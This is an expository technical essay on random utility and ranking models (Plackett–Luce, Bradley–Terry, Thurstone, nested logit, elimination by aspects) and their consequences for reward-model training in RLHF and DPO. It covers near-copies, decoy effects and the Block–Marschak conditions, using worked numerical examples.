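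The proof uses the characteristic function *c*(*t*) of the noise, which is the Fourier transform of its distribution. Pairwise choices determine only the product *c*(*t*)*c*(−*t*), which gives the size of each Fourier component but not its phase. Choices among three options also determine *c*(*s*)*c*(*t*)*c*(−*s*−*t*). If *c* is never zero, this fixes the phases too, and therefore the whole distribution up to a shift. The Gumbel's characteristic function is never zero, so choices among three options identify the Gumbel up to a shift. Yellott conjectured that the same was true of every other noise distribution, but a year later he found two different distributions that give the same choice probabilities among three options.

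There are *n*! rankings of *n* options, and for general random utility models they reveal more about the noise than choices do, as the two crowds ranking four answers showed earlier. But they add nothing within the class that Yellott's theorem covers. Yellott (1980) proved in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* that if two such models assign the same probabilities to all choices among *n* options, they also assign the same probabilities to all rankings of them.

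Yellott also derived the Gumbel from a weaker assumption than Luce's. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If we instead offer ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Among the models the theorem covers, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The highest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upward by the same amount for every drink. With normal noise, the highest draw also becomes less variable as the number of cups grows, so the drink with the best score is chosen more often.

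A developer who fits Plackett–Luce to rankings is therefore assuming that the noise is Gumbel, if it is independent and identically distributed. This is a much stronger assumption than fitting Bradley–Terry to pairs requires.

### Best down or worst up

An annotator could also rank from the bottom up, by discarding the worst answer and then the worst of those left. To keep the pairwise rates unchanged, we have to invert the weights, so the chances of discarding A, B and C are proportional to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The annotator then produces the ranking A, C, B by discarding B first, with probability 2/7, and then C rather than A, with probability 4/5. This ranking therefore has probability 8/35, or 0.229, compared with 0.190 when the annotator picks the best answer first.

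| Ranking | Built from the best down | Built from the worst up |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Both columns imply the same three pairwise rates, so pairwise data can't show which is right, however much there is. Block and Marschak proved that the two directions agree on every ranking only if all the weights are equal. For three options, they agree on a particular ranking only if the square of the middle-ranked option's weight equals the product of the other two weights. They agree on A, B, C and its reverse because 2² = 4 × 1.

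Yellott traced the disagreement to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. Ranking from the worst up is equivalent to using Gumbel noise with its sign flipped, which puts the long tail on the left. Symmetric noise, such as normal noise, gives the same probabilities in both directions.

The long right tail in Plackett–Luce makes it more likely that a poor answer will unexpectedly impress an annotator than that a good answer will disappoint one. When the model builds the ranking from the best down, the weakest answer comes first 14.3% of the time, while the strongest comes last only 10.5% of the time. Building from the worst up swaps these figures. The long right tail seems plausible when annotators look for a favourite, but less so when they check answers for errors, since one apparent error can send a good answer to the bottom.

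Yellott found by computer search that with three options the two probabilities of a ranking never differ by more than 0.05, and he concluded that an experiment could hardly detect the difference. His conclusion is too pessimistic for our weights. If annotators ranked from worst to best, a test comparing the frequencies of all six rankings would need about 200 independent rankings to have an 80% chance of rejecting Plackett–Luce at the 5% level.

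Luce's axiom fails if annotators build the ranking from the worst answer up. A then comes first 61.0% of the time and C 10.5% of the time, so the odds of A over C are 5.8 to 1 with B present and 4 to 1 without it. Choosing repeatedly from the top also stops being equivalent to drawing all the utilities once and sorting them. Repeated choice would give the ranking A, C, B a probability of 0.610 × 1/3, or 0.203, while a single draw gives 0.229. With Gumbel noise both methods give 0.190, so a developer who uses Plackett–Luce doesn't have to decide which method annotators follow.

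### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of *K* answers implies *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, and developers often fit Bradley–Terry to these pairs as if each were a separate comparison, a step statisticians call rank-breaking. But the pairs are not independent. If three answers are equally good, three independent comparisons would produce each of the six rankings with probability 1/8, for a total of 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of a circular result, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain. Ragain and Ugander point out that the ranking probabilities don't add up to 1 in the general case either.

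Even so, splitting doesn't bias the scores if Plackett–Luce is true and we keep every pair. Each pair taken alone follows Bradley–Terry exactly, so its average logistic loss is lowest at the true gap in scores, however strongly it is correlated with the other pairs. The sum of the losses is therefore lowest at the true gaps as well, and with unlimited data the fit recovers them. Azari Soufiani and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), worked out which selections of pairs have this property. Our example shows how much the selection matters:

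| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of A over B | Odds of B over C | Odds of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| The top answer against each of the others | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Neighbours only | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| The top answer against the bottom one | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.0 |

Keeping only pairs of neighbours in each ranking drops the comparison of A with C whenever B lands between them, which happens more often when A beats C than when C beats A. Keeping only the top and bottom answers retains that comparison only when B lands between them, which doubles the odds of A over C. This makes preferences look much stronger than they are, although it gives clear-cut training pairs.

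Splitting loses some precision even when it causes no bias. The next table shows how many independent comparisons of randomly chosen pairs would estimate the scores as precisely as one ranking, assuming all the answers are equally good and Plackett–Luce holds.

| Answers ranked | Pairs implied | Favourite only | All pairs, split | Full Plackett–Luce fit | Precision lost by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
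| 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 12% |

The loss approaches 25% for very long rankings. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, it is between 1% and 7%, depending on which gap we estimate. Overconfidence is a bigger problem. An analyst who treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent will report standard errors a little more than half as large as they should be.

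Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the corresponding result for rewards that are linear in known features of the response. Both the full Plackett–Luce fit and the split fit converge to the true reward, and the full fit is more efficient in large samples. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, report that an earlier analysis based on split rankings needed far more data to prove its guarantees than a later one that fitted top choices by maximum likelihood. This difference doesn't measure how much splitting itself increases the data needed, because it compares requirements for proofs and the two analyses also used different estimators.

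If the noise is not Gumbel, splitting can go wrong in other ways. When the noise is still independent and identically distributed, using all pairs remains safe as long as we fit the link function for that noise, but comparing only the top answer with each of the others does not, because that shortcut relies on Luce's axiom. If annotators build their rankings from the worst up, the shortcut gives odds of 5.8 to 1 for A over C instead of 4 to 1. Azari Soufiani and colleagues extended their analysis to normal and other noise in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (2014). When the noise differs between answers or is correlated, there may be no single link function that fits all the pairs, and the Bradley–Terry scores will then depend on which answers appeared together.

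### Rankings in language-model training

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The developers split each ranking into all its pairs and trained the reward model on them with the logistic loss. When they shuffled pairs from different prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this, and the network then had to score each response only once.

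They also divided each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine answers counted as much as a ranking of four. But the ranking of nine contains about three times as much information, according to the table above. Counting every pair equally would give it six times the weight, which is too much.

Developers can also use the Plackett–Luce formula directly. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a ranking version of DPO alongside the better-known pairwise one. It starts from the formula for the optimum of reward training, given earlier, and solves it for the reward. With *π*₀(*y*) and *π*(*y*) for the old and new probabilities of a response, the result is

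$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

(Rafailov and colleagues write *β* for what is 1/*β* here.) The Plackett–Luce weight of a response is exp(*r*), so up to a common factor it is

$$w(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

All the responses in a ranking answer the same prompt, so the unknown constant multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction in the Plackett–Luce formula and cancels. Training adjusts the language model to make the annotators' rankings as probable as possible. Before training, *π* equals *π*₀, all the weights are 1, and each ranking of three responses has probability 1/6. Suppose *β* is 1 and training makes response A four times as likely and B twice as likely, but leaves C unchanged. The weights are then 4, 2 and 1, and the ranking A, C, B has probability 0.190.

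The ranking version avoids the precision lost by splitting rankings into pairs, but it also assumes that Luce's axiom holds for every set size in the data and that annotators rank as if from the best down. If annotators order the lower ranks carelessly, a developer can keep only the first one or two factors of the formula.

### Two axioms called "independence of irrelevant alternatives"

Luce's axiom shares this name with an axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Arrow was studying rules that combine many people's rankings into one group ranking. His axiom requires that the group's order of A and B depend only on how each person orders A and B, not on where anyone places C. It concerns changes in people's opinions of C when the options are fixed, whereas Luce's concerns adding or removing C when opinions are fixed. Choice data can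 refute Luce's axiom because it is a claim about behaviour, but Arrow's is a requirement on a voting rule, so we check it by examining the rule.

A method can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose ten annotators rank three answers. Five write A, B, C, four write B, C, A, and one writes C, A, B. Six of the ten prefer A to B. But if we split the rankings into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry, B gets the highest score, with 13 wins to A's 11, and the model predicts that people prefer A to B only 43% of the time. Now suppose the four who wrote B, C, A write B, A, C instead. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, but A now gets the highest score, with 15 wins to B's 13, and the predicted rate rises to 58%.

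The fitted probabilities obey Luce's axiom both times, but the fitting procedure violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. A reward model trained on pooled rankings can therefore reverse its order of two responses when annotators change only their opinion of a third.

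## Near-identical options and correlated judgements

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route, with the same fare and timetable. A second colour of bus shouldn't persuade anyone to stop driving, so we would expect half the commuters to drive and a quarter to take each bus. Under Luce's axiom, however, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at 1 to 1. Since commuters have no reason to prefer either bus, the axiom predicts that a third of them will choose each option.

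*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) credits the problem to the economist Gerard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960. In Debreu's example, which uses records rather than buses, a listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time, whichever of two equally good recordings of the symphony is on offer. When both recordings are available, Luce's axiom lowers Debussy's share to 3/7, or 43%, so the listener would choose Beethoven more often than not despite preferring Debussy.

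Changing the noise distribution doesn't help if the noise is still independent and identically distributed. Every pair of transport options splits 50–50, so all three scores are equal, and nothing in the model distinguishes the car from a bus. Thurstone's Case V, which uses normal noise, therefore wrongly gives each option a probability of one third, just as Plackett–Luce does.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) ran a version of this test while studying how robots should predict human behaviour. They asked people online to pick a path around an obstacle. One group saw a good path on each side, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right, and 41% went left. The usual model in robotics, Luce's formula with exp(reward) as the weight, predicted 23%. Bobu's team proposed dividing each path's weight by a measure of how many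 similar paths surround it, which keeps the prediction at 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, giving a margin of error of about 16 points. That excludes 23%, but the extra paths may still have drawn some people away from the left. The team also reported that their model inferred rewards more accurately in simulations and more robustly from demonstrations to a robot arm.

### A corrected typo

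Near-copies also cause problems when people only compare pairs. Luce and Suppes (1965) and Tversky (1972) discussed a traveller who can't decide between trips to Paris and Rome. The traveller will almost always prefer the Paris trip with a small bonus to the same trip without it, but the bonus will hardly settle the choice between Paris and Rome.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot's answers. Suppose annotators split evenly between answer X and an unrelated answer Y. We correct a typo in X and call the result X⁺. Annotators prefer X⁺ to X 95% of the time, because the typo is the only difference. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so X⁺ must also beat Y at 19 to 1, or 95% of the time. Any other single-scale model gives the same result, because it assigns X and Y the same score.

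Thurstone's general law avoids this by letting the spread of the difference vary between pairs. Suppose X and Y have the same average utility and X⁺ has an average utility 0.05 higher. If the difference between X⁺ and X has a standard deviation of 0.03, X⁺ beats X with probability Φ(0.05/0.03), or 95%. If the difference between X⁺ and Y has a standard deviation of 1, X⁺ beats Y with probability Φ(0.05), or 52%. If all three utilities have equal spreads and Y is independent of the other two, the correlation between X and X⁺ is 0.999. An annotator's opinion of the content applies to both versions, so it cancels when the annotator compares them.

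These rates violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity. X⁺ beats X 95% of the time and X beats Y 50% of the time, so the strong form requires X⁺ to beat Y at least 95% of the time, while the moderate form requires at least 50%. X⁺ beats Y 52% of the time.

Moderate transitivity holds for every model with normal utilities, whatever the correlations, so correlation alone can't make such a model produce a cycle. The standard deviation of the difference between two utilities behaves like a distance, so its value for A and C is at most the sum of its values for A and B and for B and C. The gap in average utility between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. If neither of those gaps is negative, the ratio of gap to standard deviation for A and C is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios, and the same is true of the choice probabilities.

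If a developer fits Bradley–Terry to the typo example anyway, with equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, the fit has to compromise:

| Pair | Actual rate | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| X⁺ over X | 95% | 80% |
| X over Y | 50% | 35% |
| X⁺ over Y | 52% | 67% |

Annotators like X and Y equally, but X's repeated losses to its corrected version, X⁺, pull its score 0.64 below Y's. Training with a reward model that has these scores would favour Y over X only because annotators compared X with X⁺.

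### Three repairs and what they assume

Economists call Thurstone's general law the *correlated probit* model when they apply it to choices from sets of any size. Researchers don't have to specify which options are similar, since they can in principle estimate this from the data. But the model has many parameters, and it assumes that adding an option leaves the utilities of the others unchanged.

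The *nested logit* model keeps a simple formula but requires the analyst to sort the options into groups, called nests, beforehand. If option *i* belongs to nest *g*, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j \in g} e^{u_j/\lambda}} \times \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in g} e^{u_j/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{h}\left(\sum_{j \in h} e^{u_j/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}},$$

where *h* runs over all the nests and *λ* lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand fraction is the probability of choosing the nest, and the left-hand one is the probability of choosing *i* within it. With *λ* at 1 the formula reduces to Luce's. As *λ* approaches 0, a nest of identical options counts as a single option. For the commuters, with both buses in one nest, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^*λ*), which rises from a third to a half as *λ* falls. The typo example needs a *λ* of 0.027 and a gap of 0.08 between X⁺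 and X.

Luce's axiom still holds within a nest, as Cattelan notes, so the problem returns if some options in a nest are more alike than others. Nests also suit text less well than buses, because an answer may share its content with a second answer and its tone with a third, but the basic model allows it only one nest.

Tversky's *elimination by aspects* (1972) models choice as a series of eliminations. Each option has a set of aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The person picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, because they can't eliminate anything.

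In the typo example, X and X⁺ could share content with a weight of 215, while Y has different content with a weight of 216. X⁺ also has correct spelling, with a weight of 19, and X has an aspect of weight 1 for whatever occasionally leads an annotator to prefer the original. Only the aspects that differ count in a comparison, so X⁺ beats X with probability 19/20. All of X⁺'s weight counts against Y, so X⁺ beats Y with probability 234/450, or 52%. X and Y each have a total weight of 216, so each wins with probability 1/2.

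Elimination by aspects assumes that an option either has an aspect or lacks it. An analyst who doesn't know the aspects must allow for one shared by any subset of the options, which gives 2ⁿ − 3 free weights for *n* options, or 1,021 for ten. Tversky showed that the model satisfies moderate transitivity.

All three models reproduce the pairwise rates, and they make almost the same predictions when annotators choose from all three answers at once:

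| Model | X⁺ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom, with weights of 19, 1 and 1 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Correlated probit | 49.6% | 2.4% | 48.0% |
| Nested logit | 49.4% | 2.6% | 48.0% |
| Elimination by aspects | 49.5% | 2.6% | 47.9% |

An experiment with three answers would therefore easily reject Luce's axiom but would struggle to show which repair is right. Analysts have to choose between the repairs by asking which assumptions suit their options. (A mixture of groups with different tastes is another source of correlation.)

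### What pairwise comparisons can't determine

Even perfect choice data can determine only the spreads of the differences in utility between options, up to a common unit, and not the correlations themselves. Cattelan gives two sets of utilities that produce the same choice probabilities. In the first, three options have equal spreads and no correlation. In the second, the spreads differ and two of the options have a correlation of about 0.27, but every difference has the same spread as in the first.

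The typo example can also be modelled without correlation. If all three utilities are independent, X and X⁺ each have a standard deviation of 0.021, and Y has one of almost exactly 1, then the differences have the required spreads of 0.03, 1 and 1. Correlation becomes necessary when Y also has a near-copy, because independent utilities would then all need tiny spreads, which couldn't produce the large spread in the difference between X and Y.

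Pooled pairwise comparisons don't even determine the spreads of the utility differences. With *n* options, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 choice rates, one for each pair. The correlated probit model has a spread for each pair and *n* − 1 gaps in average utility. Choosing the unit fixes one of these, which leaves *n* − 2 more unknowns than rates. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that with three or more options, infinitely many versions of the model always fit the same pairwise probabilities exactly. The commuter example shows this most clearly, because each pair splits 50–50 however similar the buses are.

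Pairwise data can sometimes provide more information under the nested logit model because the analyst specifies the nests. In the typo example, comparing the 95% and 52% rates determines *λ*, but *λ* remains unknown in the two-bus example.

Paired comparisons are also more informative if the dataset records which ones came from the same person. A commuter who prefers the car to the red bus will almost always prefer it to the blue bus. If each commuter's opinions stay fixed between questions, the share of commuters who prefer the car to both buses equals the share who would choose it from all three options.

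### Asking for the best of three

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that choices among three options do determine the correlated probit model, apart from its unit and zero point, which are set by convention. Their argument starts with the rate at which people choose B over C, which is the total probability of the rankings ABC, BAC and BCA. Subtracting the rate at which people choose B out of all three, which is the total probability of BAC and BCA, leaves the probability of ABC. The probabilities of the other five rankings follow in the same way.

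From the pairwise rates the analyst can calculate each gap in average utility as a multiple of its spread. The ranking probabilities then show how strongly the differences move together. For the commuters, if *ρ* is the correlation between the car's advantage over the red bus and its advantage over the blue one, the car's share out of three is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

If all three utilities have the same spread and the car is independent of the buses, *ρ* equals (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between the buses:

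| Correlation between the buses | Car against either bus | Car against both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38.5% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

With more than three options, the analyst solves each group of three separately and uses the pairs shared between groups to put all the spreads in the same unit.

Estimating the spreads and correlations takes a lot of data. To keep the error within *ε*, each pair of options has to appear together in a number of menus proportional to 1/*ε*², so the total grows with *n*²/*ε*². The proof that a practical algorithm can achieve this rate also assumes that every ranking of any three options has a probability of at least *γ*, and the data it requires grows as *γ*⁻²⁴. In the typo example, the rarest ranking is X first, Y second and X⁺ third, with a probability of about 0.0002. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-copies,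 although a worst-case bound like this is a poor guide to how much data a typical problem needs.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others that person would prefer. A model with independent utilities can't use this ranking, because it treats a person's opinions of different items as unrelated. On simulated data where the utilities had equal averages and strong correlations, the standard logit model and a probit model trained on pairs were each right 50% of the time. Training the probit model on best-of-three choices raised its accuracy to 79%.

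Gains were much smaller on real preferences. Across datasets of sushi, jokes and films, the probit model improved by one to five percentage points when trained on best-of-three choices instead of pairs. But the probit model trained on pairs had done worse than the logit model on every dataset, so most of this improvement only closed that gap. The largest gain over the logit model was about two points, on a dataset in which every person had ranked all the sushi. Cherapanamjeri's team explain that some items in these datasets are much more popular than others, so a single score per item already predicts most choices.

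The correlations made more difference when the team used the models to design a menu. For a two-item menu, the logit model gave two kinds of tuna. The correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides people and appeals to many who don't want tuna. More people then found their favourite on the menu.

### Longer menus in reward training

Best-of-three data help only if the developer also drops Luce's axiom. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, half should choose "dog" and a quarter should choose each of the others, but a model that keeps the axiom and gives all three messages equal rewards predicts a third for each.

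The mismatch can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% another, and each menu contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers split their supporters and get 30% each, while the less popular one gets 40%. A reward model that relies on Luce's axiom matches these shares by giving the less popular answer a reward 0.29 higher than each of the others. If annotators had compared one answer of each kind, the model would have given the popular one a reward 0.41 higher.

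More generally, if the reward model gives one reward to each kind of answer, it favours whichever kind people choose more often than its share of the places on the menus. When a language model writes the menus, this can count against the kind most people prefer. If 80% of the language model's answers are of that popular kind, it fills about 66% of the places in menus of four that contain both kinds. If fewer than about 66% of people prefer it, the other kind will get a higher reward, and further training will push the language model towards that other kind. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people preferred the popular kind. Training with menus of two led the language model to produce that kind consistently, but training with larger menus led it to produce the other kind consistently.

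They also trained real reward models on answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with prompts that asked for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. The informative answers usually came from GPT-4 and the concise ones from GPT-3.5. When each menu had one answer from each source, the reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. With three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, its accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but they chose each of the three only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a real neural network, but because it used simulated annotators and such lopsided menus, it is a poor guide to the effect's size in practice.

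Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a menu into several pairwise choices. This wouldn't help in the 60–40 example if annotators report only their favourite. Each choice of a popular answer yields one win over the unpopular answer, while each choice of the unpopular answer yields two wins over popular ones. The unpopular kind averages 0.8 wins per menu choice against 0.6 for the popular kind, the same odds of 4 to 3 as before. Full rankings would solve the problem, because everyone who prefers the popular kind would rank both of its answers above the unpopular one.

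Near-identical options can cause problems for some training methods even when the comparisons are between pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of opinion in a population, uses the language model's own probabilities as the weights in Luce's formula. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can word in 100. Each wording of the first idea gets 1.5 times the weight of each wording of the second, so the total weights are 15 to 100 and the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

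### Near-copies in pairwise reward training

Standard reward training on pairs is less fragile, and Xu and colleagues consider the flaw "not pronounced" there. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that near-copies can still change the results of this training. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes any other reward. Bradley–Terry training with the usual penalty on large scores does not meet this definition.

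Their counterexample has three answers and three groups of annotators, with 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Overall, people prefer A to B 64% of the time, B to C 64% of the time, and C to A 55% of the time. Adding an exact copy of C changes how often each answer beats a randomly drawn rival (its Borda score):

| Answer | Before copying C | After copying C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54.5% | 51.4% |
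| B | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| C | 45.5% | 47.0% |

When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by this score. The copy gives B another weak opponent and A another strong one, so B overtakes A even though nobody's preferences have changed. Without the penalty, adding the copy moves A's reward from about 0.12 above B's to about 0.10 below it. These gaps are small, but strong optimisation against the reward would enlarge their effect.

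Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common because a language model tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The number of wordings annotators see for each answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses.

### Weighting answers by how crowded they are

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours, much as Bobu's team did with paths. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers. The weight *w*(*y*) is the probability that *y* is the nearest available answer to a point drawn at random from that space. Training then minimises

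$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y,y')\log F\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where *F* is the logistic link and *κ* sets the size of the penalty. If C and its copy share C's original weight, B no longer gains an extra opponent and the rewards stay as they were. When the answers are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same rewards as standard training.

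Procaccia's team tested weighted training on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the team added near-copies to the data, the highest reward moved from romance to art under standard training. Weighted training gave roughly the same rewards with and without the copies. The team built this example to show the problem and makes no claim about how often it arises in practice.

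Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the developer's choice of distance and of the space the random points come from. "He did win" and "he did not win" would be near-copies under a distance based on shared words. The weights also measure only how isolated an answer is, so a garbled answer far from all the others could get more weight than a sensible one.

The proof also assumes that choice probabilities change gradually as answers become less similar, so that people split almost evenly between near-copies. This assumption is reasonable for two paraphrases but not for the corrected typo, where a tiny change in the text produces a 95% preference. If X and X⁺ each get a quarter of the weight and Y gets half, weighted training without the penalty still puts X 0.45 below Y, compared with 0.64 for standard training, although annotators like X and Y equally.

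## Options whose appeal depends on what stands beside them

A decoy increases the share of the option it resembles, unlike a near-copy, which takes choices from that option. In a shop with two televisions, 40% of customers choose A, which has the better picture, and 60% choose B, which is cheaper. The shop then adds C, which costs a little more than A and has a slightly worse picture (though still better than B's). Only 2% of customers buy C, but A's share rises to 55% and B's falls to 43%. No model described so far can reproduce these figures, because they all assume that adding C leaves the utilities of A and B unchanged.

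### Three effects and the axioms they break

C is asymmetrically dominated, meaning that A beats it in every respect but B does not. The *attraction effect*, or decoy effect, is the rise in A's share when such an option is added to the menu. In the *compromise effect*, people favour an existing option more when a new, more extreme option makes it the middle choice. In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, as the second bus did.

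| Effect | Shares before | Shares after | Luce's axiom | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Car 50%, red bus 50% | Car 50%, red bus 25%, blue bus 25% | Broken | Kept |
| Attraction | A 40%, B 60% | A 55%, B 43%, C 2% | Broken | Broken |
| Compromise, weak form | Middle 50%, cheap 50% | Middle 40%, cheap 25%, expensive 35% | Broken | Kept |
| Compromise, strong form | Middle 50%, cheap 50% | Middle 57%, cheap 22%, expensive 21% | Broken | Broken |

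Under regularity, adding an option never raises the share of an existing option. Luce's axiom implies regularity, so any choices that violate regularity also violate the axiom.

Whether the compromise effect violates regularity depends on how researchers measure it. If adding a third option makes the middle option gain on the cheap one, that violates only Luce's axiom, but if the middle option's own share rises, that violates regularity too. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) instead measures whether the middle option becomes the most popular of the three. That alone violates neither axiom, because weights of 4, 3 and 3 in Luce's formula give the middle option 40% and each extreme 30%. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) treats the compromise effect as a violation of Luce's axiom only. It lists two violations of regularity: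 the attraction effect and its opposite, the repulsion effect, in which a dominated option helps the rival of the option that dominates it.

A random utility model can reproduce the weak form of the compromise effect, but only if some people have unusual preferences. The expensive option takes 25 percentage points from the cheap one, so a quarter of people must rank the expensive option first, the cheap one second and the middle one last. If everyone's liking fell steadily on both sides of a favourite price, the expensive option would take choices only from the middle one.

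### Why no mixture of rewards produces a decoy effect

Every random utility model obeys regularity. If A has the highest utility of A, B and C in a particular draw, it also has the higher utility of A and B in that draw, so

$$P_{ABC}(A) \le P_{AB}(A).$$

A mixture of random utility models is also a random utility model, because picking a component at random and then drawing utilities from it still gives random utilities.

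So a developer can't reproduce the rise from 40% to 55% by combining reward models, however many there are and however much their scores differ. With equal numbers of choices from the two menus, the best-fitting mixture predicts 47.5% for A in both. About 170 people per menu would usually be enough to detect a 15-point rise like this one.

The proof assumes that adding C doesn't change the components' scores or their shares of the data. A system that selects a component based on the full set of options can violate regularity, but its utilities then depend on that set.

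### The full test for random utility

Regularity is necessary for random utility, but with four or more options it isn't sufficient. Block and Marschak derived a stronger set of conditions by asking what choice shares would imply about the hidden orderings. For three options, the conditions are

$$P_{ABC}(A) \ge 0,$$
$$P_{AB}(A) - P_{ABC}(A) \ge 0,$$
$$1 - P_{AB}(A) - P_{AC}(A) + P_{ABC}(A) \ge 0,$$

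and the same with the letters exchanged. The first expression is the share of people who rank A first. The second is the share who rank C first, A second and B last, since those are the people who choose A over B but leave A when C arrives. The third is the share who rank A last. It equals the sum of two expressions of the second kind, so for three options regularity is the whole test.

In the television example, the share of people with the order C, A, B would have to be 40% − 55%, or −15%. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* shows that mixtures can produce attraction and repulsion effects if some components have negative weights. This is useful mathematically, but a component with a negative weight can't represent a group of people.

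For any number of options, the conditions are

$$\sum_{T \supseteq S} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, P_T(x) \ge 0$$

for every menu *S* and every option *x* in it, where *T* runs over all the menus that contain *S*. The sum is the share of people who rank *x* above everything else in *S* but below everything outside it. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that these conditions are also sufficient. If none of the sums is negative, some random utility model reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly.

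Choice shares can satisfy regularity and still be inconsistent with random utility. Suppose A gets 50% against B, 45% when either C or D is added, and 30% when both are. A's share falls with each addition, which satisfies regularity. But under random utility, anyone who leaves A when both are added must prefer C or D to A. Adding C alone lowers A's share by 5 points, as does adding D alone, so adding both can lower it by at most 10, but here it falls by 20. The corresponding sum is 50 − 45 − 45 + 30 = −10.

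The full test requires choice data for every possible menu. With ten options, there are 1,013 menus of two or more options and 5,120 inequalities to check, so researchers usually test a few menus where they expect a failure.

### How close a mixture can come

Mixtures can approximate any pattern that passes this test. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved this for the *mixed logit* model, which averages Luce's formula over people with different tastes:

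$$P_S(i) = \int \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}\, dG(\beta).$$

Here *x*_i lists the attributes of option *i*, *β* holds one person's weights on them, and *G* is the distribution of those weights in the population. With suitable attributes and a suitable *G*, the model can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired.

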